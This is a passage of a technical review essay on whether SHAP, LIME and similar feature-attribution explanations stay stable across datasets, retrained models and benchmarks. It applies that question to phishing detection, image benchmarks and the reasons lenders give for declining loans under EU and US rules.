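Suppose collections A and B each contain 1,000 home pages. In each collection, half the pages are phishing and half have short domain names. In A, 80% of the sites with short names are phishing, compared with 20% of those with long names. In B, these percentages are reversed. "https://" was removed before slashes were counted in A but not in B, so every address in A has no slashes and every address in B has two.

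Domain length alone is useless on the merged data, since half the short names and half the long ones belong to phishing sites. Slash count alone is useless too. But a tree can split on slash count first and then apply the right length rule for each collection, which gives 80% accuracy on both.

For a site in A with a short name, the model predicts a phishing probability of 0.80, and the base value is 0.50. Neither name length nor slash count changes the prediction without the other, so SHAP gives each of them +0.15. For a site in A with a long name, each gets −0.15. The slash count is unrelated to phishing, but the attributions are correct because the model uses the count to identify the collection.

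If a third collection kept "https://" but followed A's pattern for domain names, the merged model would apply B's rule and classify only 20% of the addresses correctly.

Mia and colleagues recommend training on merged data because their merged model did well on both collections. But the model had trained on both, so its 91–92% accuracy doesn't show whether it learned general signs of phishing or a separate set of rules for each source. They kept the two classes roughly equal within each part of the merged training data. This rules out class shares as a clue to the source, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism in the example. They acknowledge that a third dataset would be a useful test.

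### Different models or unstable explanations?

The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the models learned different things, because an unstable explainer can't change a model's predictions. The attributions may well have described both models correctly. But the researchers report only one model for each comparison, so some of the changes in rank could come from variation between retrained models, especially for correlated features.

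Retraining would help show whether the attributions differ because of the collections or because the explanations are unstable. One would first recompute the 20 features from the original addresses, using the same software for both collections. Hannousse and Yahiouche recommend keeping the addresses for this kind of reuse. One would then train, say, 25 models on different samples from each collection and explain the same addresses with all 50, using the same reference data. If models from one collection agree with each other but not with models from the other, the explanations are stable and the collections cause the difference. If models from the same collection disagree as much as models from different collections do, the explanations are unstable.

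This wouldn't show whether the collections differ because of how people built them or because the attacks differ. Training a second model to predict which collection a harmless address came from could help. Features that make this prediction easy are likely markers of the collection. If removing them raises detection accuracy across collections, the detection models had probably relied on them.

### A partial replication in 2026

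Dora, Tetarave and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment*, which compares four collections with 23 shared features. One is an older public dataset from the UCI repository, and another uses phishing addresses from the OpenPhish feed. The team made the other two, one with tools that simulate phishing attacks, such as EvilGinx, and one with a script written with help from the AI model DeepSeek.

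CatBoost, the tree-based model they explained with SHAP, scored between 95.6% and 99.98% when they evaluated it on each collection separately. These figures don't test whether a model trained on one collection works on another. But the coefficients of their logistic regressions did change sign between collections:

| Feature | UCI | OpenPhish | EvilGinx | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google listing | +0.63 | −4.13 | −1.01 | −3.75 |
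| Subdomains | +0.70 | +3.29 | +2.51 | −0.47 |
| IP address as domain | +0.49 | +0.73 | −0.24 | +2.27 |

Some of the reversals involving UCI may again come from how the classes were coded, because that dataset originally labelled them −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. That difference can't explain why subdomains have opposite signs in the OpenPhish and AI-assisted data.

The EvilGinx results contain a clearer sign of an artefact. Twelve of the 23 features, including the Google listing, web traffic and whether the page disables right-clicking, have exactly the same coefficient, −1.0089. Regularised logistic regression gives identical columns equal weights, so these 12 probably had matching values for every address. In that case they are duplicates of a single feature, perhaps filled with a default value by the feature-extraction software.

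The SHAP results are hard to interpret. For CatBoost, Dora and colleagues report values of up to about 0.40 on the UCI data but only 0.003 on the AI-assisted data. They explain that the classes in the AI-assisted data are so well separated that no single feature dominates. But SHAP values have to add up to the prediction minus the base value. Even 38 features, the most in any of the four collections before selection, would add up to only 0.11 at 0.003 each, which is too little to move a prediction from a base value near 0.5 to a confident yes or no.

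*Web2VecPhishingDataset* (Frąszczak and Fraszczak, 2026) combines newly collected websites with external datasets in a single processing pipeline, which may make a fuller replication easier.

### Agreement between SHAP and LIME in intrusion detection

Models that detect attacks in network traffic can have similar problems. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) removed features such as IP addresses and checksums from one of their datasets because these features might not generalise. An IP address could simply identify the machine that the dataset's creators used for their attacks.

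The researchers, from the University of Augsburg, the University of Würzburg and two other institutions, studied a different kind of disagreement, between SHAP and LIME explanations of the same model. Some of them had found in earlier work that agreement depended strongly on the dataset and sometimes on the model. They suspected that correlated features caused the disagreement, since SHAP and LIME can each pick a different feature from a correlated pair. So they tested whether selecting ten features before training would increase agreement.

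They measured how many of the top five features SHAP and LIME shared, and how many matched in order before the first mismatch. A feature counted only if both methods gave it the same sign. They compared six selection methods on three public datasets, using a random forest and a neural network.

On synthetic data with duplicated features, grouping correlated features and keeping one from each group improved agreement the most. When the extra features were pure noise, the same method did worse than no selection, because it kept some of the noise.

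The gains on real traffic were mostly small and inconsistent. For the neural network on the CICIDS2017 dataset, cutting about 70 features to ten raised agreement between explanations only slightly with most selection methods. The method that raised agreement most also lowered the F1 score by about 5%. On Edge-IIoTset, the random forest's explanations shared nearly all their top features without selection, and for the neural network, selection sometimes reduced agreement.

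Removing a correlated feature can also discard useful information. In a small demonstration, a linear regression predicted the sum of two highly correlated features perfectly when it had both. With only one of them, its mean squared error was 0.53 or 69.8, depending on which one remained.

Explainers can agree more even when neither the model nor the explanation is better. When Dietz and colleagues added informative features to their synthetic data, choosing ten features at random gave the best agreement on order but much lower accuracy. They suggest that a random choice often included only one strong feature, which both explainers ranked first.

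## Benchmarks across many datasets: what they average and what they leave out

An explainability benchmark repeats the same comparison of attribution methods on many datasets. Its designers choose the datasets, train or download a model for each, and run every method on the same cases. They score the attributions on several metrics, such as faithfulness and stability, then average the scores or ranks to give each method one number. A developer can use these numbers to choose a method if the ranking also holds for her own data.

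OpenXAI, which Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, is an early example. It also compares explanation quality between majority and minority subgroups of people, such as men and women. It can therefore detect gaps like those between patient groups, but it doesn't test whether explanations are worse for people who default than for people who repay.

### Eleven methods, eleven datasets

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attribution methods that give each pixel in an image a number. The study used three models: ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a transformer) and CLIP (a transformer trained to match images with text). The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and ten medical datasets in the MedMNIST collection.

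For each model and dataset, the benchmark ranks the methods on six metrics and averages the six ranks. Insertion and deletion measure how the model's confidence changes as pixels are added or removed in order of attribution. Infidelity compares the attributions with the effect of changing the image. PIC and AIC test whether the highlighted regions are enough to recover the prediction. Sensitivity measures how much the attributions change when the image changes slightly.

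An average rank can leave out a lot of information. The ranks below are calculated from the ResNet-50 scores on ImageNet in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | PIC | AIC | Infidelity | Sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4.50 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.83 |

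Guided Backpropagation has the best average of all 11 methods but doesn't come first on any metric. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, comes first on three metrics and last or nearly last on two.

PIC and AIC also have identical scores in every row of the supplement's ImageNet tables, so the average counts one result twice. The scores should differ, because PIC measures the model's confidence while AIC measures whether its answer is correct.

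The main paper gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67 for the same model and dataset, which would make it the best method. That figure doesn't follow from the scores in the supplement, so small differences in the main paper's ranks deserve little weight. Here are some of its averages for ResNet-50:

| Method | ImageNet | CT scans | Eye images | Microscopy | Skin | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
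| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 4.42 | 4.72 | 5.50 | 4.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 2.33 | 4.17 | 4.67 | 6.67 |
| Vanilla Gradients | 8.50 | 4.83 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 6.33 | 3.83 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 5.50 | 4.22 | 4.50 | 4.83 |

Grad-CAM goes from best on ImageNet to worst on CT scans, while Vanilla Gradients, the simplest method, goes from second worst to joint best. Over all 11 methods, the rank correlation between ImageNet and CT scans is about −0.4 for ResNet-50 and 0.2 for ViT-Base. The model matters too. SmoothGrad ranks first overall for ResNet-50 and eleventh for ViT-Base. (The ranks for ViT-Base somehow run to 12.)

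Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, which seems right, but the low correlations don't show that each dataset has its own best method. The CT results average 18 rankings, from three datasets and six metrics. If all 18 rankings were random, the methods' average ranks would have a standard deviation of about 0.75, and the actual figure is 0.81. So apart from Grad-CAM's poor result, the benchmark hardly distinguishes the methods for ResNet-50 on CT scans.

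### The datasets that left and the ones that stayed

Kowsar and colleagues excluded two of MedMNIST's 12 datasets of 2D images, ChestMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST. In the main text, they attribute both exclusions to severe class imbalance, but in the supplement they give that reason only for ChestMNIST and say they excluded PneumoniaMNIST because its metrics varied too much.

Excluding ChestMNIST is defensible, because if a model gives every patient the same answer, we learn little about explanation methods by ranking its explanations. But the exclusion means that a hospital trying to detect a rare disease can't use the benchmark to choose a method, or to find out whether any of them works.

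Excluding PneumoniaMNIST is harder to defend because a study of reliability should detect unstable results, and removing the dataset that produces them makes the remaining results look more stable. Both excluded datasets consist of chest X-rays, so the benchmark no longer includes any.

The exclusions also didn't remove the problem. The supplement marks two of the remaining datasets, TissueMNIST and RetinaMNIST, because ResNet-50 assigned nearly all their test images to a single class. Kowsar and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.80, but a model can reach that and still put nearly every image in one class, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases.

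The benchmark also evaluates explanations only for correctly classified images. When a model puts nearly everything in one class, the images it classifies correctly are nearly all from that class. The ResNet-50 results for these two datasets therefore mainly describe explanations for one class in each, although the benchmark reports them as results for the whole dataset.

On both datasets, all 11 methods score exactly 0.500 on PIC and AIC, so they tie at rank 6 on two of the six metrics. This narrows the spread of their average ranks. The average ranks run from 5.00 to 7.00 on RetinaMNIST, compared with 2.00 to 9.17 on OCTMNIST, the other set of eye images. Including RetinaMNIST in an average across datasets makes the methods look more alike than they are.

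On TissueMNIST, Occlusion and a variant of Integrated Gradients have the same insertion and deletion scores, and both have a sensitivity of exactly zero. Perhaps both returned blank maps, which get a perfect stability score because they never change.

### ERI-Bench: a score for not changing

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, introduced ERI-Bench, which measures several kinds of stability. If $\Delta$ is the average distance between an explanation and its counterpart after a small change, the reliability score is

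$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

An explanation that never changes scores 1, and one with an average distance of 1 scores 0.5. The benchmark reports results for four kinds of change: noise in the input, a redundant feature, the next moment in a time series, and the next saved version of the model during training.

The table shows the published numbers for SHAP on EEG recordings of brain activity, smartphone sensor data about people's movements, and electricity demand in Norway.

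| Change | EEG | Movement | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.949 | 0.755 | 0.977 |
| Redundant feature | 0.914 | 0.765 | 0.977 |
| Next moment | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.875 |
| Next model version | 0.841 | −0.289 | 0.559 |

In their appendices, Sengupta and colleagues read these as scores, so SHAP does well on the electricity data and badly on the movement data. They explain the difference by noting that electricity demand follows a smooth daily cycle, while people switch abruptly from sitting to walking. They used Deep SHAP with 100 reference cases and say its approximation becomes unstable when the data jump or when many sensors record nearly the same thing.

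That may be true, but some of the difference would occur even with a perfect explainer, because the reasons for the model's prediction should change when someone stands up. The researchers acknowledge that the score for consecutive moments is not meaningful for every task. They also used a different type of network for the electricity data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

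A more basic problem is that the paper labels the same numbers as distances, for which lower is better. If they are distances, SHAP's scores under noise become 0.51 for EEG, 0.57 for movement and 0.51 for electricity, making movement its best dataset. The researchers themselves read the numbers both ways. For Integrated Gradients at the next moment, they treat 0.024 on EEG as a distance and report an excellent score of 0.977, but treat 0.003 on movement as a poor score. The −0.289 in the table is impossible under either reading. Until someone corrects the table, it is weak evidence about which datasets suit SHAP.

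Sengupta and colleagues also tested whether high-scoring explanations are useful. An explainer that gave everyone the same attributions scored 1, but a model built on its output had no predictive power. A simple gradient method scored 0.21 for consecutive moments, but a model built on its top features explained 87% of the variation in the outcome.

The paper's own method, MCIR, gets a perfect score by construction. According to the paper's proof, if two features are identical, MCIR gives both of them zero, even if the model's prediction depends only on them. If a bank accidentally included income twice, MCIR's explanation would be perfectly stable but would give income no importance.

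Class imbalance can raise such a score too. If a lower prevalence made every attribution 23 times smaller, as in the earlier log-odds example, a distance of 0.5 would become 0.02 and the score would rise from 0.67 to 0.98, even though the explanations would be no more stable. Dividing the distance by the size of the explanation prevents this. ERI-Bench's listed settings include this division for noise, but the formula doesn't require it.

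### FASS: only where the prediction stays the same

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) scores the stability of explanations only when a small change to an image leaves the predicted class the same. If the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog", the explanation should change too. The benchmark also reports the retention rate, which is the share of cases where the predicted class stays the same.

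The FASS study tested four attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four models and three image datasets. FASS averages three kinds of similarity between the explanations before and after an image is disturbed: their spatial pattern, the order of their values, and the overlap of their 100 highest values. Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every model and dataset. Kowsar and colleagues found nearly the opposite for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where Grad-CAM ranked tenth of 11 methods on sensitivity. They measured the largest change under small disturbances, while FASS measures average similarity after larger ones, so "most stable" can mean different things even for the same model and dataset.

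The retention rates, averaged over models and datasets, were often tiny:

| Change to the image | Mean retention | Highest retention |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| Rotation by 15° | 30.9% | 88.1% |
| Heavy compression | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| Brightness raised by half | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar didn't fine-tune the models on the two datasets other than ImageNet, which probably explains much of this. They warn that the scores for the last three changes are unreliable, and that their comparison of geometric and other changes is mostly between rotation and noise.

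The retention rates are also inconsistent. The paper reports an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet over the five changes, but even the highest rates in the table average only 40.8%. Reporting retention is still an improvement, because without it readers couldn't tell that some scores are based on less than 1% of the images.

When most predictions are the majority class, a single retention rate can hide the loss of many minority-class cases. Suppose a model predicts that 950 of 1,000 applicants will repay and 50 will default. A small change to the data leaves 98% of the "repay" predictions and 40% of the "default" predictions unchanged. The benchmark keeps those 931 and 20 applicants, so its retention rate is 95%. But it drops 30 of the 50 predicted defaulters, and their share of the cases falls from 5% to 2.1%. A small error in the data could reverse the decision for those 30 people.

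A model that predicts "repay" for everyone would have a retention rate of 100%.

The filter can also keep cases it arguably should drop. If a patient's predicted risk of lung cancer rises from 0.6% to 6%, the predicted class is still "no cancer" at a threshold of 50%. Her attributions have to change to account for the tenfold increase in risk, but FASS would count that change as instability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest also limiting how far the model's confidence may move, but they haven't tested this. For a rare outcome, the limit should probably apply to the log-odds, because a change from 0.6% to 6% is only 5.4 percentage points.

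### A mean of 0.93

None of these three benchmarks reports its stability scores by outcome class. Suppose one did, for 950 loans that borrowers repaid and 50 on which they defaulted, with stability scores from 0 to 1:

| Method | Repaid | Defaulted | Mean over all loans | Mean of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Method A's mean stability score is 0.93 because it averages 0.95 for non-defaulters, who make up 95% of the data, and 0.55 for defaulters, who make up the other 5%. It ranks first, although its explanations for defaulters are far less stable than method B's. Even if A scored zero for every defaulter, its mean would fall only to 0.90.

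Averaging over datasets can also hide a method's poor result on one of them. A method that scores 0.93 on nine datasets and 0.63 on a tenth has a mean of 0.90, and a bank whose data resemble the tenth wouldn't know from the mean to avoid the method.

Giving the classes equal weight helps with the ranking, but it still produces a single score, which can be noisy. If scores for individual defaulters have a standard deviation of 0.25, their mean has a standard error of 0.035 with 50 defaulters. A random sample of 100 loans would contain only about five defaulters, which raises the standard error to 0.11. Benchmark designers should therefore choose the cases to explain separately for each class, as the lung cancer study did in its follow-up comparison. The frost study scored only the rare class.

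A useful report would give a separate score for each class within each source and dataset, along with the number of cases and the retention rate. If one hospital supplies 45 of the 50 patients with a disease, and explanations for those 50 are unstable, separate tables for classes and for sources will both show a gap, but neither will show whether that hospital's healthy patients have the same problem.

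The report should also state what its spread measures. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet as 4.50 ± 4.72, where 4.72 is the spread over the six metrics. It doesn't measure how much the result would change if the model were retrained or the explainer were run again. Measuring those requires repeating each step separately. The spread between individual cases matters too, since a mean of 0.90 could include a few people whose explanations change completely.

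The same table should list excluded datasets and the reason for excluding each. If a model predicts one class for nearly everyone in a dataset, the table should report that instead of a rank.

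## What the findings mean for explanations in use

The applicant in the reference data example wants a 48-month loan and has debts equal to 40% of her income. Suppose the lender's model scores her application and the lender declines it. SHAP software divides the score among the features, and the lender sends her a letter listing the largest contributions as reasons. Three months later, she appeals. The stated reasons could change at every step, even if her details and the decision stay the same.

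| Step | What might change | Effect on the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The lender has just retrained the model on new loans | The new model may decline her for different reasons |
| Explanation | The software draws new reference rows, or the lender picks another comparison group | The same score splits differently among the features |
| Letter | The lender lists only the top three or four features | A small change near the cut-off adds or removes a reason |
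| Appeal | The lender has a newer model or a new data source | The explanation may describe a model that never assessed her first application |

If the lender answers the appeal with its current model, the explanation may be accurate for that model but wrong about the original refusal. The lender therefore needs to keep the old model. The current model will decide a new application, however. If the refusal letter gave the applicant's debts as the reason and she paid some off, a retrained model that puts more weight on savings might still decline her.

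A new data source can change attributions even if nobody retrains the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* simulated this by replacing people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP value of age while their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features hardly changed, so a letter that lists only the main reasons for a decision would usually have stayed the same.

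### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

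It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amended Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Article 86 isn't in the postponed chapter, and the Omnibus doesn't change the dates of duties it doesn't address, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The right therefore appears to apply already, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

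Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, and to contest such decisions. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, this overlap may limit Article 86's practical impact. The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

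In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a declined applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. According to the official commentary, these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help. For scoring systems, acceptable methods include choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed.

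These comparisons can produce different main reasons. In the loan example, debt contributes +0.455 and loan length +0.238 when the comparison group is all borrowers. Suppose the comparison group is instead people who only just passed, with average debts of 38% and average loans of 37 months. Debt then contributes 0.05 × 2 = +0.10 and loan length 0.02 × 11 = +0.22, so loan length becomes the main reason.

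None of these rules explicitly requires reasons to stay the same when a lender retrains its model or reruns its software, but the American rule requires them to be accurate. If two runs explain the same model against the same population and rank the features differently, at least one ranking is wrong, although different rankings from two different models can both be right.

### The same refusal, explained five times

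Hwang and colleagues show how much the reasons given for a prediction can vary between runs. Their model gave Alice, the German Credit applicant, a 94% probability of being a bad risk. They explained this prediction five times, each time with 100 new reference rows.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
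| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

Hwang and colleagues call a feature part of the "stable core" if it reaches the top three in at least four of five runs. Alice is an extreme case because she has no such feature, while the median applicant in the dataset has three. The rule is lenient, since a feature that reaches the top three in only 60% of runs would still pass about a third of the time.

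Across all applicants, the top three features differed between two runs in 28% of comparisons on German Credit and 49% on GMSC, a larger credit dataset. They differed in 30% of comparisons on a diabetes dataset and 24% on census income data. All four figures are for the same type of neural network. The closest figure for a letter that gives four reasons comes from German Credit, where the top four features differed in 35.8% of comparisons, averaged over four ways of choosing the reference rows.

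By a measure based on the size of the attributions, the same explanations looked stable. Hwang and colleagues compared each measure with a random baseline. For sizes, they randomly divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features and calculated the typical distance between two such divisions. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which randomly disturbs a shared order $\pi_0$:

$$P(\pi)\propto q^{\,m(\pi,\pi_0)}$$

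Here $m$ is the number of feature pairs that the ranking $\pi$ puts in the opposite order from $\pi_0$, and $q$ sets the amount of disorder. The threshold was the lowest distance obtained when $q$ was varied from 0.3 to 0.5. Hardly any comparisons exceeded the threshold for sizes, but many exceeded the one for rankings.

The contrast comes partly from the thresholds. On German Credit, the threshold for the top three features is a Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) of 0.298, but replacing a single feature gives a distance of 0.5. Any replacement in the top three therefore exceeds the threshold, so the random baseline doesn't filter out any of these changes.

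The threshold for sizes has the opposite problem when defaults are rare. By the paper's formula, it is about 0.125 for GMSC, where 6.7% of borrowers default. If the model gives a borrower a 2% probability of default and the base value is 6.7%, her attributions add up to −0.047. If they all have the same sign, two explanations of her score can be at most 0.047 × √2, or 0.066, apart, even if they have no features in common. That is about half the threshold, so explanations for low-risk borrowers like her could hardly have failed this test.

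A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. Explanations generally varied more for predictions near 50%, but on GMSC, several types of model had less stable feature rankings for predictions above 90% or below 10%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for these predictions are so small and close together that a little noise reorders them.

Using more reference rows makes the top three features more stable. On GMSC, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut changes in the top three from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes dataset, using all 313 training rows almost eliminated them. More rows also take more computing time. With 100 rows, one run for 9,000 GMSC applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant. At that rate, five runs for a single declined applicant would take less than a minute.

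### A score for agreement between models

A lender usually tries several types of model before choosing one. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, proposes using them to estimate how far an explanation depends on that choice. For a case $x$ on which $k$ models make the same prediction, the reliability score is the average rank correlation between their SHAP values:

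$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x),\phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr)$$

The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. To test the score, it calculated $R$ from four of the models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when $R$ was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when $R$ was below 0.5.

Thackshanaramana warns that these thresholds have no formal guarantee. They come from the same datasets as the two percentages, so a lender that adopts them assumes that its own data behave similarly. The lender could avoid this assumption by running the same test on its own past applicants.

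Two explanations can also have a high rank correlation even when their most important features differ. With 20 features, swapping the top two lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.998. Across the study's datasets, 76.8% of model pairs that made the same prediction differed in at least one of the top three features.

The score is little evidence of whether the SHAP rankings would stay the same after retraining on new data. In one experiment, the study trained XGBoost twice on the same data with different random seeds, and the rankings matched perfectly. But with its default settings, XGBoost uses every row and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed probably changed nothing, whereas retraining on next year's loans would change the model.

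### The order of checks

A lender that wants to know whether its stated reasons stay the same when it retrains its model should first measure how much the explainer's attributions vary across repeated runs on the same model. Otherwise it can't tell whether a difference in attributions between two retrained models comes from the models or from the explainer.

**1. The lender reruns the explainer on a fixed model**, explaining the same cases several times against random samples from the same reference population. The age-band study uses the variation between such reruns as a noise floor for judging other changes. The change in SHAP's attribution for age exceeded this floor under all six ways of grouping ages, with a median of 2.4 to 59 times the noise. The change in LIME's attribution exceeded it under only two. Without the reruns, LIME's noise could have looked like an effect of the age bands.

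An exact algorithm for trees makes this check nearly unnecessary if the reference data stay fixed. Its running time depends on the model. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, used SHAP's tree algorithm to explain predictions for 5,000 network traffic records, which took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost. But XGBoost's top features changed more often than the random forest's when small changes to the input left the predicted class the same.

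**2. Lenders can retrain the model on resamples with the real default rate.** The resamples should have the same default rate as the data for the deployed model, because a balanced resample tests a model the lender doesn't use. The credit experiments suggest this check matters most when there are few defaults. At Tolay's speeds, explaining 5,000 declined applicants with 29 retrained models would take 5.6 hours for random forests and 43 seconds for XGBoost, plus training time. The main limitation is that resamples reuse the same past loans, so they can't show how the reasons would change after a recession.

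**3. Results should be reported by class and source.** An overall average can hide unstable explanations for defaulters, as it did in the benchmarks. Lenders never learn whether the people they declined would have defaulted, so they can report results by actual outcome for past borrowers but only by decision for declined applicants. Some groups will be too small for a precise estimate.

**4. Recording the reference data.** The record should include the reference rows, their dates and default rate, the random seed, the software version, and whether the attributions are in probabilities or log-odds. Keeping it takes little effort and lets the lender reproduce the original explanation on appeal, but the lender has to start recording at the first check. The reference rows are other customers' personal data, which limits how long a European lender can keep them. Even a complete record doesn't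 show that the lender chose a sensible comparison group.

**5. Lenders can leave out unstable rankings.** If debt and loan length keep swapping places in the ranking, the lender can list both without an order. It can also combine near-duplicates, such as salary and bonus, into one reason. An American lender must still give reasons, so if the set of reasons keeps changing, it needs a more precise explainer or a different model.

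### When does a ranking hold?

Suppose a lender retrains its model 25 times, and debt ranks above loan length in 18 of the models. If both orders were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 4.3% of the time, so the difference would be significant under an ordinary sign test. The test shows only that debt usually ranks higher. A declined applicant gets an explanation from just one model, and 28% of the models rank loan length above debt.

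It is more useful to decide in advance how many reversals are acceptable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of retrained models would reverse the order, the lender needs 29 models without a reversal, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. Twenty-five models without a reversal are not quite enough. If the lender allows one reversal, it needs 46 models.

If a lender tests many pairs of features, some will pass by chance. The age-band study corrects for this with Holm's method, in which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With 16 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.003, which takes 55 models without a reversal.

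The tests also need the right unit of analysis. Five explainer runs make ten pairs, which shouldn't be treated as independent observations because each run appears in four pairs. The age-band study avoids a similar mistake by reducing each person's repeated results to a single median before testing.

These tests can't make up for missing data. If a lender has only 40 defaults, training 1,000 models on resamples of them will give a precise estimate of how often those models disagree, but it won't show what the lender would have learned from another 40 defaults.

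### Monitoring attributions after deployment

A lender may have to wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, but it can calculate attributions immediately. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) defines "explanation shift" as a difference between the explanations of a model's predictions on the training data and on new data.

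One way to detect such a shift is to train a second model to classify cases as old or new from their attributions alone. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out cases means that the second model can't distinguish old cases from new ones. A higher AUC means that the attributions have changed, and the second model's most important features indicate which attributions to examine. Mougan Navarro reports that monitoring attributions detects changes in a model's behaviour more sensitively than monitoring the data directly. For example, a change in a feature that the original model ignores should not raise an alarm.

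The model and reference data have to stay fixed, or the monitor will mostly detect the lender's own changes. The monitor can also miss the most harmful kind of drift. Suppose high debts become twice as risky but the applicants stay the same. The old model gives everyone the same scores and attributions as before, so the monitor detects nothing, although the model is now wrong. Only new data on defaults would reveal this.

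Changes in a small group are also hard to detect. If 6% of applicants get completely different attributions and everyone else's stay the same, even a perfect second model would have an AUC of only about 0.56. Monitoring each group separately would help if the lender can identify the groups in advance. An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the new explanations are worse.

### Models that need no explainer

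A lender can avoid some of these problems with a model simple enough to read, such as a short scorecard that adds up points. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A scorecard has no explainer noise, and if the applicant appeals, the lender can show her exactly how many points she lost for her debts.

Thackshanaramana's results give some support to this view. Two linear models that made the same prediction had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 6.7% of comparisons, compared with 10.0% for tree-based models and 34.4% for neural networks. Logistic regression was only modestly less accurate than XGBoost, averaging 79.2% over the 24 datasets against 82.7%. But accuracy can be misleading when defaults are rare, so a lender should compare the models by the cost of their mistakes on its own loans.

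A readable model still changes when the lender retrains it, especially if the data contain few defaults or strongly correlated features. Its ranking of reasons also depends on the comparison group, as it did for the linear model in the loan example. A simple model can also miss real differences, as the pooled hospital model did with haemoglobin.
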